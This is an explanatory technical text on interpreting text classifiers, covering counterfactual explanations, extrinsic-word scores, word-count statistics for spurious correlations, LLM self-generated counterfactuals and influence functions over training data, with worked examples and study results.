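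When the words of an edit are undone one at a time, each reversal that leaves the label unchanged should stay in place. Suppose an edit adds both "awful" and "terrible" to a review, and either word is enough to make the label negative. Undoing only "awful" leaves the label negative, and so does undoing only "terrible". Someone who restored the full edit after each test would conclude that neither word mattered. Linked words should be undone together, because undoing only some of them can leave a broken sentence, and the classifier's response to that is as hard to interpret as its response to LIME's fragments.

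Replacing a word removes one word and adds another, and querying the text with only the old word removed can separate the two effects. XPROAX's counterfactual "i hate the story" replaces "love" with "hate", and the random forest labels it negative. XPROB's list for the same text contains "this story i", which is also labelled negative but adds no new words and lacks only "love". If the forest ignores word order, losing "love" is enough to flip the label, so the "hate" example gives no evidence that "hate" has any effect of its own.

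### One counterfactual among many

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a five-word review has about 50,000 versions with one word replaced and about a billion with two replaced. Nobody knows how many of these flip the label, and an explanation shows perhaps five. Asking for the smallest edit doesn't settle which ones to show, because edits can tie. "The desserts were very good." and "the desserts were very great." both flip the Yelp network's label and differ from the original by one word.

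The choice of example matters more when the alternatives suggest different explanations of how the classifier works. In XPROB's "the desserts are very delicious too bland.", added praise flips the label even though the complaint stays. A reader who sees only "the desserts were very good." may think the label can't change unless the complaint is removed.

An accurate explanation can still hide a fault if it is selective. Suppose a social network removes a comment as hate speech, and the classifier would accept the comment if its author either deleted an insult or replaced a dialect word with a standard one. The company could show the author only the version without the insult. Checking that version would confirm that the label flips, but would not show that the dialect word also affects the decision. Finding the second version requires a new search, and no search of this kind can prove that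 every important alternative has been found.

### Flips that are correct

Because "The desserts were very good" is a positive review, even a perfect classifier would change the label, so the flip is not evidence of a flaw.

XPROB found a different kind of flip for "stay the hell away from this book". Cai and colleagues list "stay away from this book" as one of the counterfactual examples, and the Amazon network labels it positive. The new text is still a warning, so the label is wrong.

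To tell these cases apart, a reader has to judge whether the true label changed as well. For a classifier with two labels, the possibilities are:

| | Classifier's label changes | Classifier's label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| True label changes | Both labels are right, or both are wrong | Exactly one label is wrong |
| True label stays the same | Exactly one label is wrong | Both labels are right, or both are wrong |

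More queries can't fill in the true labels. People have to do that, and for sarcasm or hate speech they may disagree.

The model's original decision may also be wrong. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* illustrates its prompts with a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Given "An animal is running outside", the model answers yes to "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field." When "animal" becomes "cat", it answers no. The correct answer is no both times, because an animal running outside need not be a dog with a ball. A reader who assumed the first answer was right would think the edit explained sound reasoning.

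### From a few examples to a rule

Several matching examples can make a rule seem established when it has many exceptions. If someone draws five texts at random from a large collection and the classifier labels all five as the rule predicts, the share of exceptions could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence (the value of p that solves (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05). It would take 59 matching texts to bring that limit below 5%. The examples in an explanation are even weaker evidence for a rule, because the method picks them from around one text rather than at random.

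Readers generalise too far from an example even more easily when it comes with a plausible reason. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Five other language models tried to predict the second choice from the first choice and its explanation, and all five got it wrong.

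One more query, with the genders swapped, was enough to disprove the rule, but someone had to think of trying it.

### Language models that explain their own decisions

A counterfactual that a large language model writes for its own decision is only a prediction until someone checks it. In 2025, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tested whether such counterfactuals are valid, meaning they flip the decision, and minimal, meaning no smaller change would flip it.

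Testing for minimality requires knowing every smaller change that would flip the label, which is impractical for free text. The researchers therefore used short descriptions built from two to four features. For example, a model had to decide from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000, or from floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether a house cost more than $1.5 million. A third task concerned heart disease. Each of seven models classified every possible combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, which gave the researchers a complete map of its decisions. For each valid counterfactual, they calculated

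excess distance = distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the nearest one that works

on a scale where 1 is the greatest distance between any two descriptions in the task.

OpenAI's o3 produced a valid counterfactual every time it was simply asked for one, but the average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible value for all four features in 46% of cases. o3 would call a 10,000-square-foot house with five bedrooms expensive, but that example hardly helps anyone find the point where its answer changes.

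When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only about 40% of o3's counterfactuals were valid, though the valid ones came within 0.02 of the nearest one on average. Average validity across the seven models fell from 97% to 36% on the income task. The share of counterfactuals that were exactly minimal rose from 3% to 15%, averaged over all models and tasks, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

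The study tested several possible causes:

- **Wording:** Twenty rewordings of each prompt gave similar results for Llama 3.3 70B on the house task.
- **Unstable decisions:** The same model's decisions on income varied little when the question was reworded. Of its invalid counterfactuals, 91.4% stayed invalid under all 50 wordings.
- **Measuring distance:** In a separate test, o3 always picked the nearest of four descriptions, so difficulty with the distance measure can't explain its failures.
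- **Predicting itself:** In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if some other model made the decision. Telling it to predict itself raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

These were toy tasks, and the newest models in the study date from early 2025. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found a similar pattern on real text with seven open models. On single-sentence film reviews, six of the models achieved validity between 84% and 99%, but they made large changes to do so. The edit distance for valid counterfactuals averaged between 42% and 76% of the length of the longer text, original or counterfactual.

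They also gave the models school arithmetic, where a counterfactual must produce a particular new answer. Validity was at most 13% when they asked for a counterfactual without further guidance. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When they asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed one weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26.

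The check can go wrong if the model still sees the earlier conversation. For Mistral Small 24B, validity on the arithmetic problems was 0% in a fresh conversation but 86% when the original answer and the request for a counterfactual remained visible. The model may have repeated the answer its counterfactual was meant to produce. Keeping the earlier conversation visible can also lower validity. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 92% to 54% on film reviews.

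Larger models are more reliable at editing a text so that their own label for it changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. With a plain prompt for minimal changes to film reviews, the label flipped 3% of the time for the smallest Llama model and 82% for the largest. For Qwen, the rate rose from 17% to 94%. Across all the tests, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. For minimality, the study measured only how close the edited text was to the original, so it doesn't overturn the 2025 result.

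The paper also tested a prompt that told the model to list the words behind its decision first and then change only those. For Qwen 2.5 32B on film reviews, the edits were smaller than with the plain prompt, and the share that fell on words people had marked as evidence rose from 43% to 60%. These counterfactuals looked more plausible, but the flip rate fell from 92% to 82%. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the flip rate rose in 11 and fell in nine, including all six with Qwen models of 14 billion parameters or more.

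Models do reveal something about their decisions when they explain them in ordinary prose. Mayne, who had also led the 2025 study on decision boundaries, worked with a partly different team on the 2026 paper that contains the GPT-5.2 dilemma. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions from seven datasets on subjects such as health and income. Five other language models predicted each model's answers to similar questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated

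normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered. It ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the errors. Explanations from the model itself also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The figure for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%. The predictors were language models, and people might benefit more or less.

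Training may improve models' predictions about themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models on the results of real edits to their prompts. The models became substantially better at predicting whether removing a hint from the prompt would change their answer, a task the training had not covered. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for explanations that mention the factors that influenced its decision and leave out those that did not.

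A user can check whether a model's self-written counterfactual is valid by asking the model to classify it in a new conversation, and can often make a valid one smaller with more queries. If o3 answers with the largest possible house, the user can reduce one feature at a time, ask o3 to classify each version in a new conversation, and keep every reduction that still changes the original classification. This only requires o3 to classify houses, which it can do even if it can't predict where its classifications change.

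## What do words from outside the text, and word counts, add?

Highlights can only mark words that are in the text, and with examples the reader has to work out which words made the difference. XPROAX and XPROB therefore also list extrinsic words, which occur in the generated neighbourhood but not in the explained text. XSPELLS lists the most common words in its factual and counterfactual examples. Either list can suggest an edit that the reader would not have thought of. However, the reader can check an example's label with a single query, but has to put a listed word into a sentence before testing it.

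### How an absent word gets a score

XPROAX fits a linear formula to the classifier's probabilities, as LIME does, but it uses up to 400 generated neighbouring texts instead of fragments of the input. Cai and colleagues give the formula one coefficient for every word in this neighbourhood. "Good" doesn't occur in "the desserts were very bland", but it does occur in some of the neighbours, so the regression can estimate how the output differs between texts with and without it.

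The formula adds a word's coefficient only for texts that contain the word. "Good" therefore contributes nothing to the formula's output for the dessert review itself, and its coefficient is a forecast about other texts. If w stands for a word's coefficient,

- adding "good" should change the output by w(good), and
- replacing "bland" with "good" should change it by w(good) − w(bland).

The Yelp network's probability of "positive" is 0.01 for the original review and 0.91 when "good" replaces "bland". To match both outputs, the formula needs w(good) − w(bland) = 0.90. Many pairs of coefficients satisfy this:

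| w(good) | w(bland) | Forecast for replacing "bland" with "good" | Forecast for adding "good" and keeping "bland" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.90 | 0 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| +0.45 | −0.45 | +0.90 | +0.45 |
| 0 | −0.90 | +0.90 | 0 |

Standard regression software would return the middle row, which splits the credit equally, but the two outputs give no reason to prefer it. Only texts with both words or neither can separate their effects. Of the ten examples that XPROAX prints for this review, two contain neither word and none contains both. A strong highlight on "bland" and a high rank for "good" may therefore be largely the same effect shown twice.

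### Testing a listed word

In the 2021 version of XPROAX, Cai and colleagues connect an extrinsic word to the explained text by editing the word into it. For each possible position i, they calculate

Σ log( P(w | wᵢ₊ⱼ) + ε ), summed over j from −l to l

where P(w | wᵢ₊ⱼ) is how likely the new word w is near the word at position i + j, estimated from the neighbourhood. The sum covers l words on each side, and ε is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The word goes into the position with the highest total, either as an addition or in place of a word already there.

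Their example is the review "would not recommend.", which the classifier labels negative. Replacing "not" with the extrinsic word "definitely" gives "would definitely recommend.", which the classifier labels positive. They conclude that the adverb plays an important role in switching the decision. However, removing "not" might have been enough. Querying "would recommend." would show whether it was, and querying "would definitely not recommend." would show what "definitely" does when "not" stays.

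A second case shows how easy it is to build a plausible explanation on a listed word. A random forest labels the complaint "fries are n't worth coming back." positive. XPROAX ranks "not" as the most important extrinsic word, with a negative effect. The forest probably ignores word order, and "not" may simply be more common in complaints, but Cai and colleagues take the ranking as proof that the forest can handle negation and has trouble only with the form "n't".

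Replacing "n't" with "not" in the fries review would test whether the spelling accounts for the error. A recommendation such as "do not miss the fries" would test whether the forest treats "not" as evidence of a negative review even when the sentence is praise.

### "Sausage" and "rooms"

For the dessert review, XPROAX listed "good", "sausage" and "rooms". Neither noun expresses an opinion, but the network rated "the rooms were very good." barely positive (0.56, against 0.91 with "desserts") and "the sausage were very good." negative. To find out why, Cai and colleagues checked the network's 20,000 training reviews, half positive and half negative. They found that each noun occurred fewer than 20 times. "Rooms" occurred twice as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, and "sausage" more than four times as often. They believe that the network learned both words as shortcuts for a negative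 label, and that "sausage" had the stronger effect because its imbalance was greater.

LIME could not have listed either noun, since neither is in the review. A developer who saw only the highlights would have learned that the network reacts to "bland", as it should. The extrinsic words exposed a fault that affects other reviews, including favourable ones about sausages.

The explanation fits the counts, but two words are not much evidence for it. The sausage sentence also has a grammatical error that the others lack, and the network may have reacted to "sausage were". Comparing "the sausage was very good." with "the dessert was very good." would test this. Retraining the network on reviews where each noun appears equally often under both labels would test the explanation more directly.

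### What the list depends on

The surrogate ignores word order. "The desserts were good, not bland" and "the desserts were bland, not good" contain the same words, so the surrogate gives them the same output even if the classifier does not. Cai and colleagues accept this loss to keep the surrogate simple. The loss matters most for words like "not", "but" and "too", whose effect depends on what follows them.

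A coefficient can also come from a single text. If "sausage" occurs in only one neighbour, ordinary regression sets its coefficient so that the formula matches that text exactly. Suppose the formula predicts 0.9 from the other words in "the sausage were very good." and the network returns 0.4. "Sausage" would then score −0.5, as would any other word in its place that occurred nowhere else. Such a score is useful for finding a surprising sentence, but it is based on only one observation.

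Different explainers also produce different neighbourhoods, and so different lists. In each row of this table, the text and the classifier are the same for all three explainers:

| Explained text | Classifier | ABELE | XPROAX | XPROB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the desserts were very bland." | LSTM network | good | good, sausage, rooms | great, delicious, excellent |
| "i love this story" | random forest | worst, best | hate | poor, terrible |
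| "excellent sta for beginning french students." | BERT | please, not | disappointing, worst | ridiculous, but |

"Good" is the only word that two explainers list for the same text. Most of the others are ordinary words of praise or complaint, so the lists broadly point to the same conclusion, that the classifiers react to opinion words. But only XPROAX found the two nouns. ABELE lists "please" for the French title because all five of its counterfactual examples are the same sentence, "please sta for the french courses."

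The stricter cut-off that Cai and colleagues used in 2024 would leave only "good" on the list. A developer could still notice the sausage sentence among the examples, but the list would no longer draw attention to it.

### Counting words in the examples

XSPELLS counts words instead of scoring them. Cai and colleagues print its summary for "i love this story", which the random forest labels positive. The table shows reconstructed counts, which are the smallest whole numbers that match the published frequencies to within 0.001.

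| Word | Factual examples | Counterfactual examples |
|---|---|---|
| love | 0.220 (9 of 41 words) | not listed |
| story | 0.122 (5 of 41) | 0.152 (5 of 33) |
| beautiful | 0.049 (2 of 41) | not listed |
| would | not listed | 0.060 (2 of 33) |
| book | not listed | 0.060 (2 of 33) |

"Story" is the second most common word on the factual side and the most common on the counterfactual side. Someone who read either column alone might think it important. A comparison of the two columns shows otherwise. If a word makes up a of the A words on one side and b of the B words on the other, then

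log-odds ratio = ln [ (a / (A − a)) / (b / (B − b)) ]

standard error = √( 1/a + 1/(A − a) + 1/b + 1/(B − b) )

A log-odds ratio of zero means the word is equally common on both sides. For "story", the ratio is ln[(5/36) / (5/28)] = −0.25 with a standard error of 0.68, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The word is common because the generator produced variations on a text that contains it.

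The counts are too small to support Cai and colleagues' conclusion from the two frequencies that "story" barely affects the decision. The 95% interval runs from −1.59 to 1.08, so the odds of finding "story" on the factual side could be a fifth of those on the other side or three times as high. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats each word as an independent draw, and one of the factual examples contains "story" twice.

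"Love" looks more promising, but the summary omits its count on the counterfactual side. That count is at most 2, because a higher one would have ranked "love" above "would" and "book". A count of 2 gives a log-odds ratio of 1.5 (standard error 0.8), and a count of 1 gives 2.2 (standard error 1.1). Either way, "love" leans towards the positive label by about two standard errors. Readers wouldn't have to guess like this if the summary gave both counts for every word in one list, instead of two separate lists of top words.

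The published summary for the dessert review lists "within", "num" and "days" at 0.067 each. These words probably belong to the Amazon title about French students, but they are uninformative there too. A frequency of 0.067 fits one occurrence in fifteen words, and the five factual examples that Cai and colleagues print for that title contain fifteen words, each occurring once, after common function words are removed. "Within", "num" and "days" are the first three words of the first example, so the program apparently broke a fifteen-way tie by taking words in order. The counterfactual list has the same fault. Its words, "atrocious", "dvd" and "used", at 0.083 each (one in twelve), are the first three words of the first counterfactual example.

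More text would help with ties and chance differences. If a word makes up 20% of the words on one side and 10% on the other, each side needs about 100 words before the difference reaches two standard errors. Cai and colleagues point out that XSPELLS can overlook relevant words because it draws on only the few texts in one leaf of its tree. Counting over a whole neighbourhood of several hundred labelled texts would avoid this.

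Even a large difference in frequency would not show that the classifier uses the word. A word can be common on one side because the generator tends to write it next to another word that does affect the label. Counts also leave out the classifier's probabilities. In XPROAX's ten examples for the dessert review, "rooms" occurs once, in a counterfactual example, so a count would associate it with the positive label. But the probability of "positive" is 0.35 lower with "rooms" than with "desserts" in the same sentence. The surrogate uses probabilities, so it can detect that "rooms" shifts the prediction towards the negative label.

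### Counting words in the training data

Cai and colleagues explained the behaviour of "sausage" by counting it in the training data. Developers can also start there and look for every word that goes with one label suspiciously often, if they have the data. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a statistical test for this. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences have a particular label, the test calculates

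z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

where p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information, which is one half for two equally common labels. A large z means that the imbalance is unlikely to be chance.

They applied the test to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). With three labels, p₀ is one third. Because they tested all 28,000 words in the vocabulary, they used a strict threshold, a z of about 5. At that threshold, a word that occurs 100 times stands out if at least about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, while about 36% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times.

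Earlier studies mostly ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which in a balanced dataset is the same as ranking them by p̂ alone. A word that occurs once then gets the highest possible score, so researchers had to add arbitrary frequency cut-offs. The z test found many more suspicious words, including very common ones that were only slightly imbalanced across labels. "For" and "to" had the highest scores for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

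To check whether models pick up such slight imbalances, Gardner and colleagues gave single words instead of sentence pairs to an ALBERT model (a small relative of BERT) trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, a dataset about a hundred times smaller, the difference was 2.2 points. They caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in a sentence, a concern that also applies to LIME's fragments.

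The test would not have found "sausage". With two labels, a word that always appears with the same label gets a z of √n, where n is the number of times it occurs, so it must occur at least 25 times to reach 5. No word that occurs fewer than 20 times can be significant, however uneven its split between the labels. A split of 12 to 6 for "rooms" would give a z of 1.4, and a split of 13 to 3 for "sausage" would give 2.5. By chance alone, about one neutral word in four would have a split as uneven as that of "rooms", and about one in fifty would have a split as uneven as that of "sausage".

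The network may still have learned to rely on "sausage". The test checks whether the way people collected the data favours a word, but a network also learns from coincidences in the reviews it is trained on. Among a thousand rare neutral words, about twenty would be as lopsided as "sausage" by luck, and a classifier might learn any of them. Extrinsic words can reveal such a case because they come from querying the classifier, but only if the generator produces the word.

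### What a correlation in the data leaves open

Gardner and colleagues take the radical view that, in language understanding, any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Even "amazing" in a film review should not predict the label, because negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning. They accept that using "amazing" helps a system that only has to classify reviews accurately, but they are concerned with testing whether a machine understands how people express opinions.

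They also show why more data does not remove the correlations. Suppose a word starts out equally common under two labels, but people discard a share r of the texts that contain it and have one of those labels. The other label's share of the word's occurrences then approaches 1/(2 − r), or two thirds when r is one half. Collecting more texts in the same way leaves this share unchanged and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

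Editing the texts can make words more balanced between labels, but only if the edits change the label about half the time. Gardner and colleagues compared two sets of hand-edited texts. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits involving a typical word changed the answer 43% of the time, and almost no word in the edited questions was strongly linked to one answer. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the words were as unevenly split between labels as before.

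Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words is not enough. They give a training set of four texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| "very good" | positive |
| "very bad" | negative |
| "not good" | negative |
| "not bad" | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so a test of single words shows no correlation. A classifier can still get all four right by memorising the word pairs, and it would then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing every combination of words would prevent this but leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that many correlations are worth learning, because people rely on default meanings whenever the context is incomplete. On this view, a high z for "delicious" in restaurant reviews is not a fault, and a person has to judge which of the flagged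 words are shortcuts.

The choice of statistic also determines which words a developer sees first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) looked for word pairs linked to contradiction in SNLI. A common score, local mutual information, multiplies the strength of the link by how often the pair and the label occur together, so it favours frequent pairs that mean little. Only one explicit negation, "nobody is", made its top 15. When Jaimes replaced the frequency with its logarithm, negations rose to the top. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead favours rare words.

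None of these statistics involves the classifier, so *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) adds a second step that tests whether a trained classifier uses the patterns found by counting. A language model proposes patterns, each a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program keeps those significantly linked to a label in one part of the data and again in another. GPT-4o then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, and the program measures how far the classifier's probability for the linked label falls. Of 100 rewrites checked, 94 kept the correct label.

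| Training data | Classifier | Patterns tested | Patterns used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | BERT and RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | BERT | 5 | 0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | BERT | 8 | 0 |

BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same sentence pairs, so the counts were identical, but three patterns linked to contradiction affected BERT's predictions and not RoBERTa's. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second formed a pattern that affected neither model. Yet the odds of the linked label were ten times higher with this pattern than without it (an odds ratio of 10). A strong correlation in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a particular classifier uses the pattern.

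For film reviews, the patterns were sentiment words with average odds ratios of about 5, and removing them changed the probability by less than one percentage point on average. The rewrites had to preserve the review's sentiment, so other words had to express the same opinion. The result therefore shows that BERT did not depend on those particular words, not that it ignores words like "amazing". It comes from a single training run on each dataset. Where several patterns occur in one text, the rewrites remove them together, so the measured effect can overstate what each one does.

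Patterns can capture more than single words can. In the toxic comment data, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. Of the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava found, six contained names of demographic groups, covering six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked. A developer learns little from a list of insults, since a toxicity filter should react to them. But a link between a group's name and the toxic label can lead the filter to remove harmless comments about that group.

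The program still misses rare words. Ravuru and Srivastava searched for patterns in 5,000 texts per task, and a word as rare as "sausage" in the Yelp data would occur fewer than five times in that many texts, too few to pass the significance test. The program would therefore never try removing it.

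## What do examples from the training data reveal that generated ones cannot?

Querying the Yelp network shows that it labels "the sausage were very good." negative, but not how it learned to do so. Word counts pointed to a few training reviews that mention sausages, most of them negative, but counts can't show whether those reviews caused the behaviour.

A generated example shows how the trained classifier behaves near the explained text, but a training example can show what made it behave that way, if the classifier would have decided differently without that example in its training data. A training example can also expose a labelling mistake that the classifier learned, because people usually label training texts, whereas the classifier itself labels generated ones. Finding such examples requires the training data and usually the classifier's weights, which a user with access only to an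 interface doesn't have.

### Retrieval by similarity

The cheapest approach is to look up the training texts most similar to the explained one. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, compare texts by the numbers in the classifier's last layer before the output. If f is this list of numbers for the explained text and fᵢ the list for training text i, the similarity can be

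−‖f − fᵢ‖², or f · fᵢ, or cos(f, fᵢ)

Two texts that share no words can still be close by these measures if the classifier represents them similarly. But Pezeshkpour and colleagues warn that a similar training text may have had no influence on the decision.

### The influence formula

The direct way to measure a training text's effect on a decision is to remove the text, retrain the classifier and see how the decision changes. Doing this for each of 10,000 training texts means retraining 10,000 times. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) avoid this by using a technique from statistics to calculate how the trained weights would shift if one training text counted slightly more. They use the result to estimate the effect of removing that text.

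Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied this to text classifiers. With their choice of sign, the influence of training text z on the decision about text x is

I(z, x) = ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

with these symbols:

- L(x) is the loss on the explained text, −ln of the probability that the classifier gives to its own predicted label.
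- L(z) is the loss on the training text, calculated from the probability of its training label.
- ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of how steeply the loss changes with each of the classifier's weights. The ᵀ turns the first list on its side so that the product is a single number.
- H is the Hessian, a table describing how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of z into the shift in weights that the rest of the training data allows.

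Dividing I(z, x) by the number of training texts estimates how much L(x) would rise if the model were trained without z. With 10,000 training texts, a score of 500 means a rise of 0.05, which would lower a probability of 0.90 to about 0.86. A training text z therefore supports the prediction if its score is positive and works against it if the score is negative.

### Why a similar text may have little influence

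For logistic regression, Koh and Liang work the formula out in full. Writing x and z for the texts' numerical features, it becomes

I(z, x) = ± (1 − pₓ)(1 − p_z) · xᵀH⁻¹z

The sign is positive if z's training label matches the label predicted for x. The classifier gives probability pₓ to the label it predicts for x and probability p_z to z's training label. Similarity retrieval with a dot product uses only xᵀz.

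The factor 1 − p_z gives more weight to training texts that the classifier fits less well. Suppose a near-copy of the dessert review has a p_z of 0.99 and a less similar review has 0.60. The factor is 0.01 for the near-copy and 0.40 for the other review, so the near-copy has less influence unless its last term is more than forty times as large as the other review's.

The Hessian accounts for the other training texts. If hundreds of negative reviews contain "bland", removing one hardly changes what the classifier learned about the word. Few reviews mention "sausage", so removing one of those can have a much larger effect.

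A training example can make a classifier less confident in a prediction that matches the example's own label. Koh and Liang found one such example in a classifier that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. A training image of a seven made the classifier less confident that another image showed a seven, because the two images were very different as inputs to the model. In tests on text, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only a modest correlation between ranking training examples by similarity and ranking them by influence.

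### Where highlights and influential texts agreed

Han and colleagues compared influence with word highlights on two tasks, using BERT classifiers trained on 10,000 examples each. One classified film-review sentences by sentiment and was right 89.6% of the time. The other decided whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference) and was right 84.6% of the time. They computed the highlights by multiplying the gradient by each word's representation.

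To check the influence scores, the researchers removed a tenth of the training examples, retrained the classifier and measured its confidence in the original predictions. They repeated this with five random starting points.

| Training examples removed | Change in confidence, sentiment | Change in confidence, inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive tenth | −6.0% | −11.6% |
| Most opposing tenth | +0.2% | +2.0% |
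| Tenth with scores nearest zero | −1.3% | +1.0% |
| Random tenth | −1.7% | +0.1% |

Removing the supportive examples had by far the largest effect, so the scores are informative. But each removal covered 1,000 examples, so the check can't show that the top-ranked example mattered more than the hundredth.

For sentiment, the highlights and the influential examples agreed. Training sentences that contained the word with the strongest supporting highlight tended to have higher influence. Han and colleagues also deleted one word from the explained text and recalculated the influence scores. The table shows what share of the ten most influential training examples remained in the top ten.

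| Word deleted | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest support for the label | 65% | 46% |
| Middling score | 84% | 79% |
| Strongest opposition to the label | 76% | 33% |

Han and colleagues expected the strongest supporting word to change the list of influential training examples most, as it did for sentiment. For inference, the strongest opposing word changed the list more, and training examples containing the strongest supporting word were not more influential. They conclude that word highlights suit tasks where single words indicate the answer and may fail where the answer depends on how words relate.

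The highlighting method may be partly to blame, since it often missed the decisive words that Bastings and colleagues planted when they tested it on BERT. The inference comparison also used only 30 sentence pairs.

### The pattern that influence exposed

Those 30 pairs came from HANS, a test set in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. In one pair, the classifier correctly labelled "The secretary encouraged the manager" as following from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary." Highlighting words in this pair could not show that the overlap itself mattered.

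The most supportive training examples had nothing to do with managers, but as in the test pair, the two sentences in each example shared many words. In one, both sentences were "Because you're having fun." In another, they were "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price." These examples suggest that the classifier treated shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other.

To measure this, Han and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve relating each training example's word overlap to its influence. A positive coefficient on the squared term means overlap is high among both strongly supportive and strongly opposing examples. The coefficient averaged about 0.0033 for HANS pairs, whichever label the classifier chose, but 0.00065 for 50 ordinary pairs. When the researchers added "not" to the second sentence, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, and the coefficient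 for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003. The classifier apparently also drew on training examples with negation after the change.

Han and colleagues stress that finding a pattern in influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the classifier used it. The examples may share something else that nobody noticed. To help check, someone could generate a new example by rewording the second sentence so that it shares fewer words with the first but keeps its meaning, then run the classifier on it.

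Whether influence exposes the pattern also depends on how it is calculated. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked at HANS pairs that BERT had wrongly labelled as following. With the plain influence formula, the average overlap in the top-ranked training example was 0.43, barely above the 0.40 for random examples. It was 0.55 with a version that ignores the length of the gradients and 0.56 with similarity in the classifier's own representation. The plain formula tends to put the same few hard training examples at the top of every list. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used only BERT's final layer to calculate influence, while Han and colleagues had trained its last four layers, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

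Similarity according to a general-purpose sentence model did no better than chance (0.39). Such a model can find texts that resemble the explained one, but it cannot identify which features are important to the classifier.

### Highlighting words inside training texts

A list of influential training texts doesn't show what made them influential. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) therefore highlights words inside those texts. One version calculates how steeply the influence score changes with each word's numerical representation. Another trains a logistic regression to distinguish the most influential texts from the least influential by their words, then lists the words with the largest weights.

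They tested this on two known shortcuts, the reliance on ratings in film reviews that the MiCE edits had exposed and the word overlap in HANS. Reversing the rating flipped BERT's label for 34 of 100 test reviews. For reviews, the table shows how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words. For inference, it shows how often the top word in a retrieved training example occurred in both of that example's sentences.

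| Method | Film reviews: rating found | Inference: shared word found |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 2% | 17% |
| Integrated gradients on the explained text | 78% | not applicable |
| Influential texts, all words counted equally | 0% | 32% |
| Influential texts, words scored by gradient | 98% | 38% |
| Similar texts, words scored by gradient | 84% | 72% |
| Similar texts, words scored by logistic regression | 99% | not tested |

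The combination found the ratings more reliably than ordinary highlights did, and influential texts without highlights did not find them. Choosing texts by similarity worked at least as well as choosing them by influence for finding a pattern, but this doesn't show that the similar texts caused the pattern. The test was also favourable because every test review contained a rating. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their approach is that it needs a suitable set of difficult test texts.

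Training examples also revealed shortcuts that nobody had reported. In a classifier for toxic tweets, ordinary highlights pointed to tokens such as "you" and "@", while the training examples also revealed "white", "trash" and "!". Masking "white" flipped the label of 33% of the tweets that contained it, compared with 2% for a random word.

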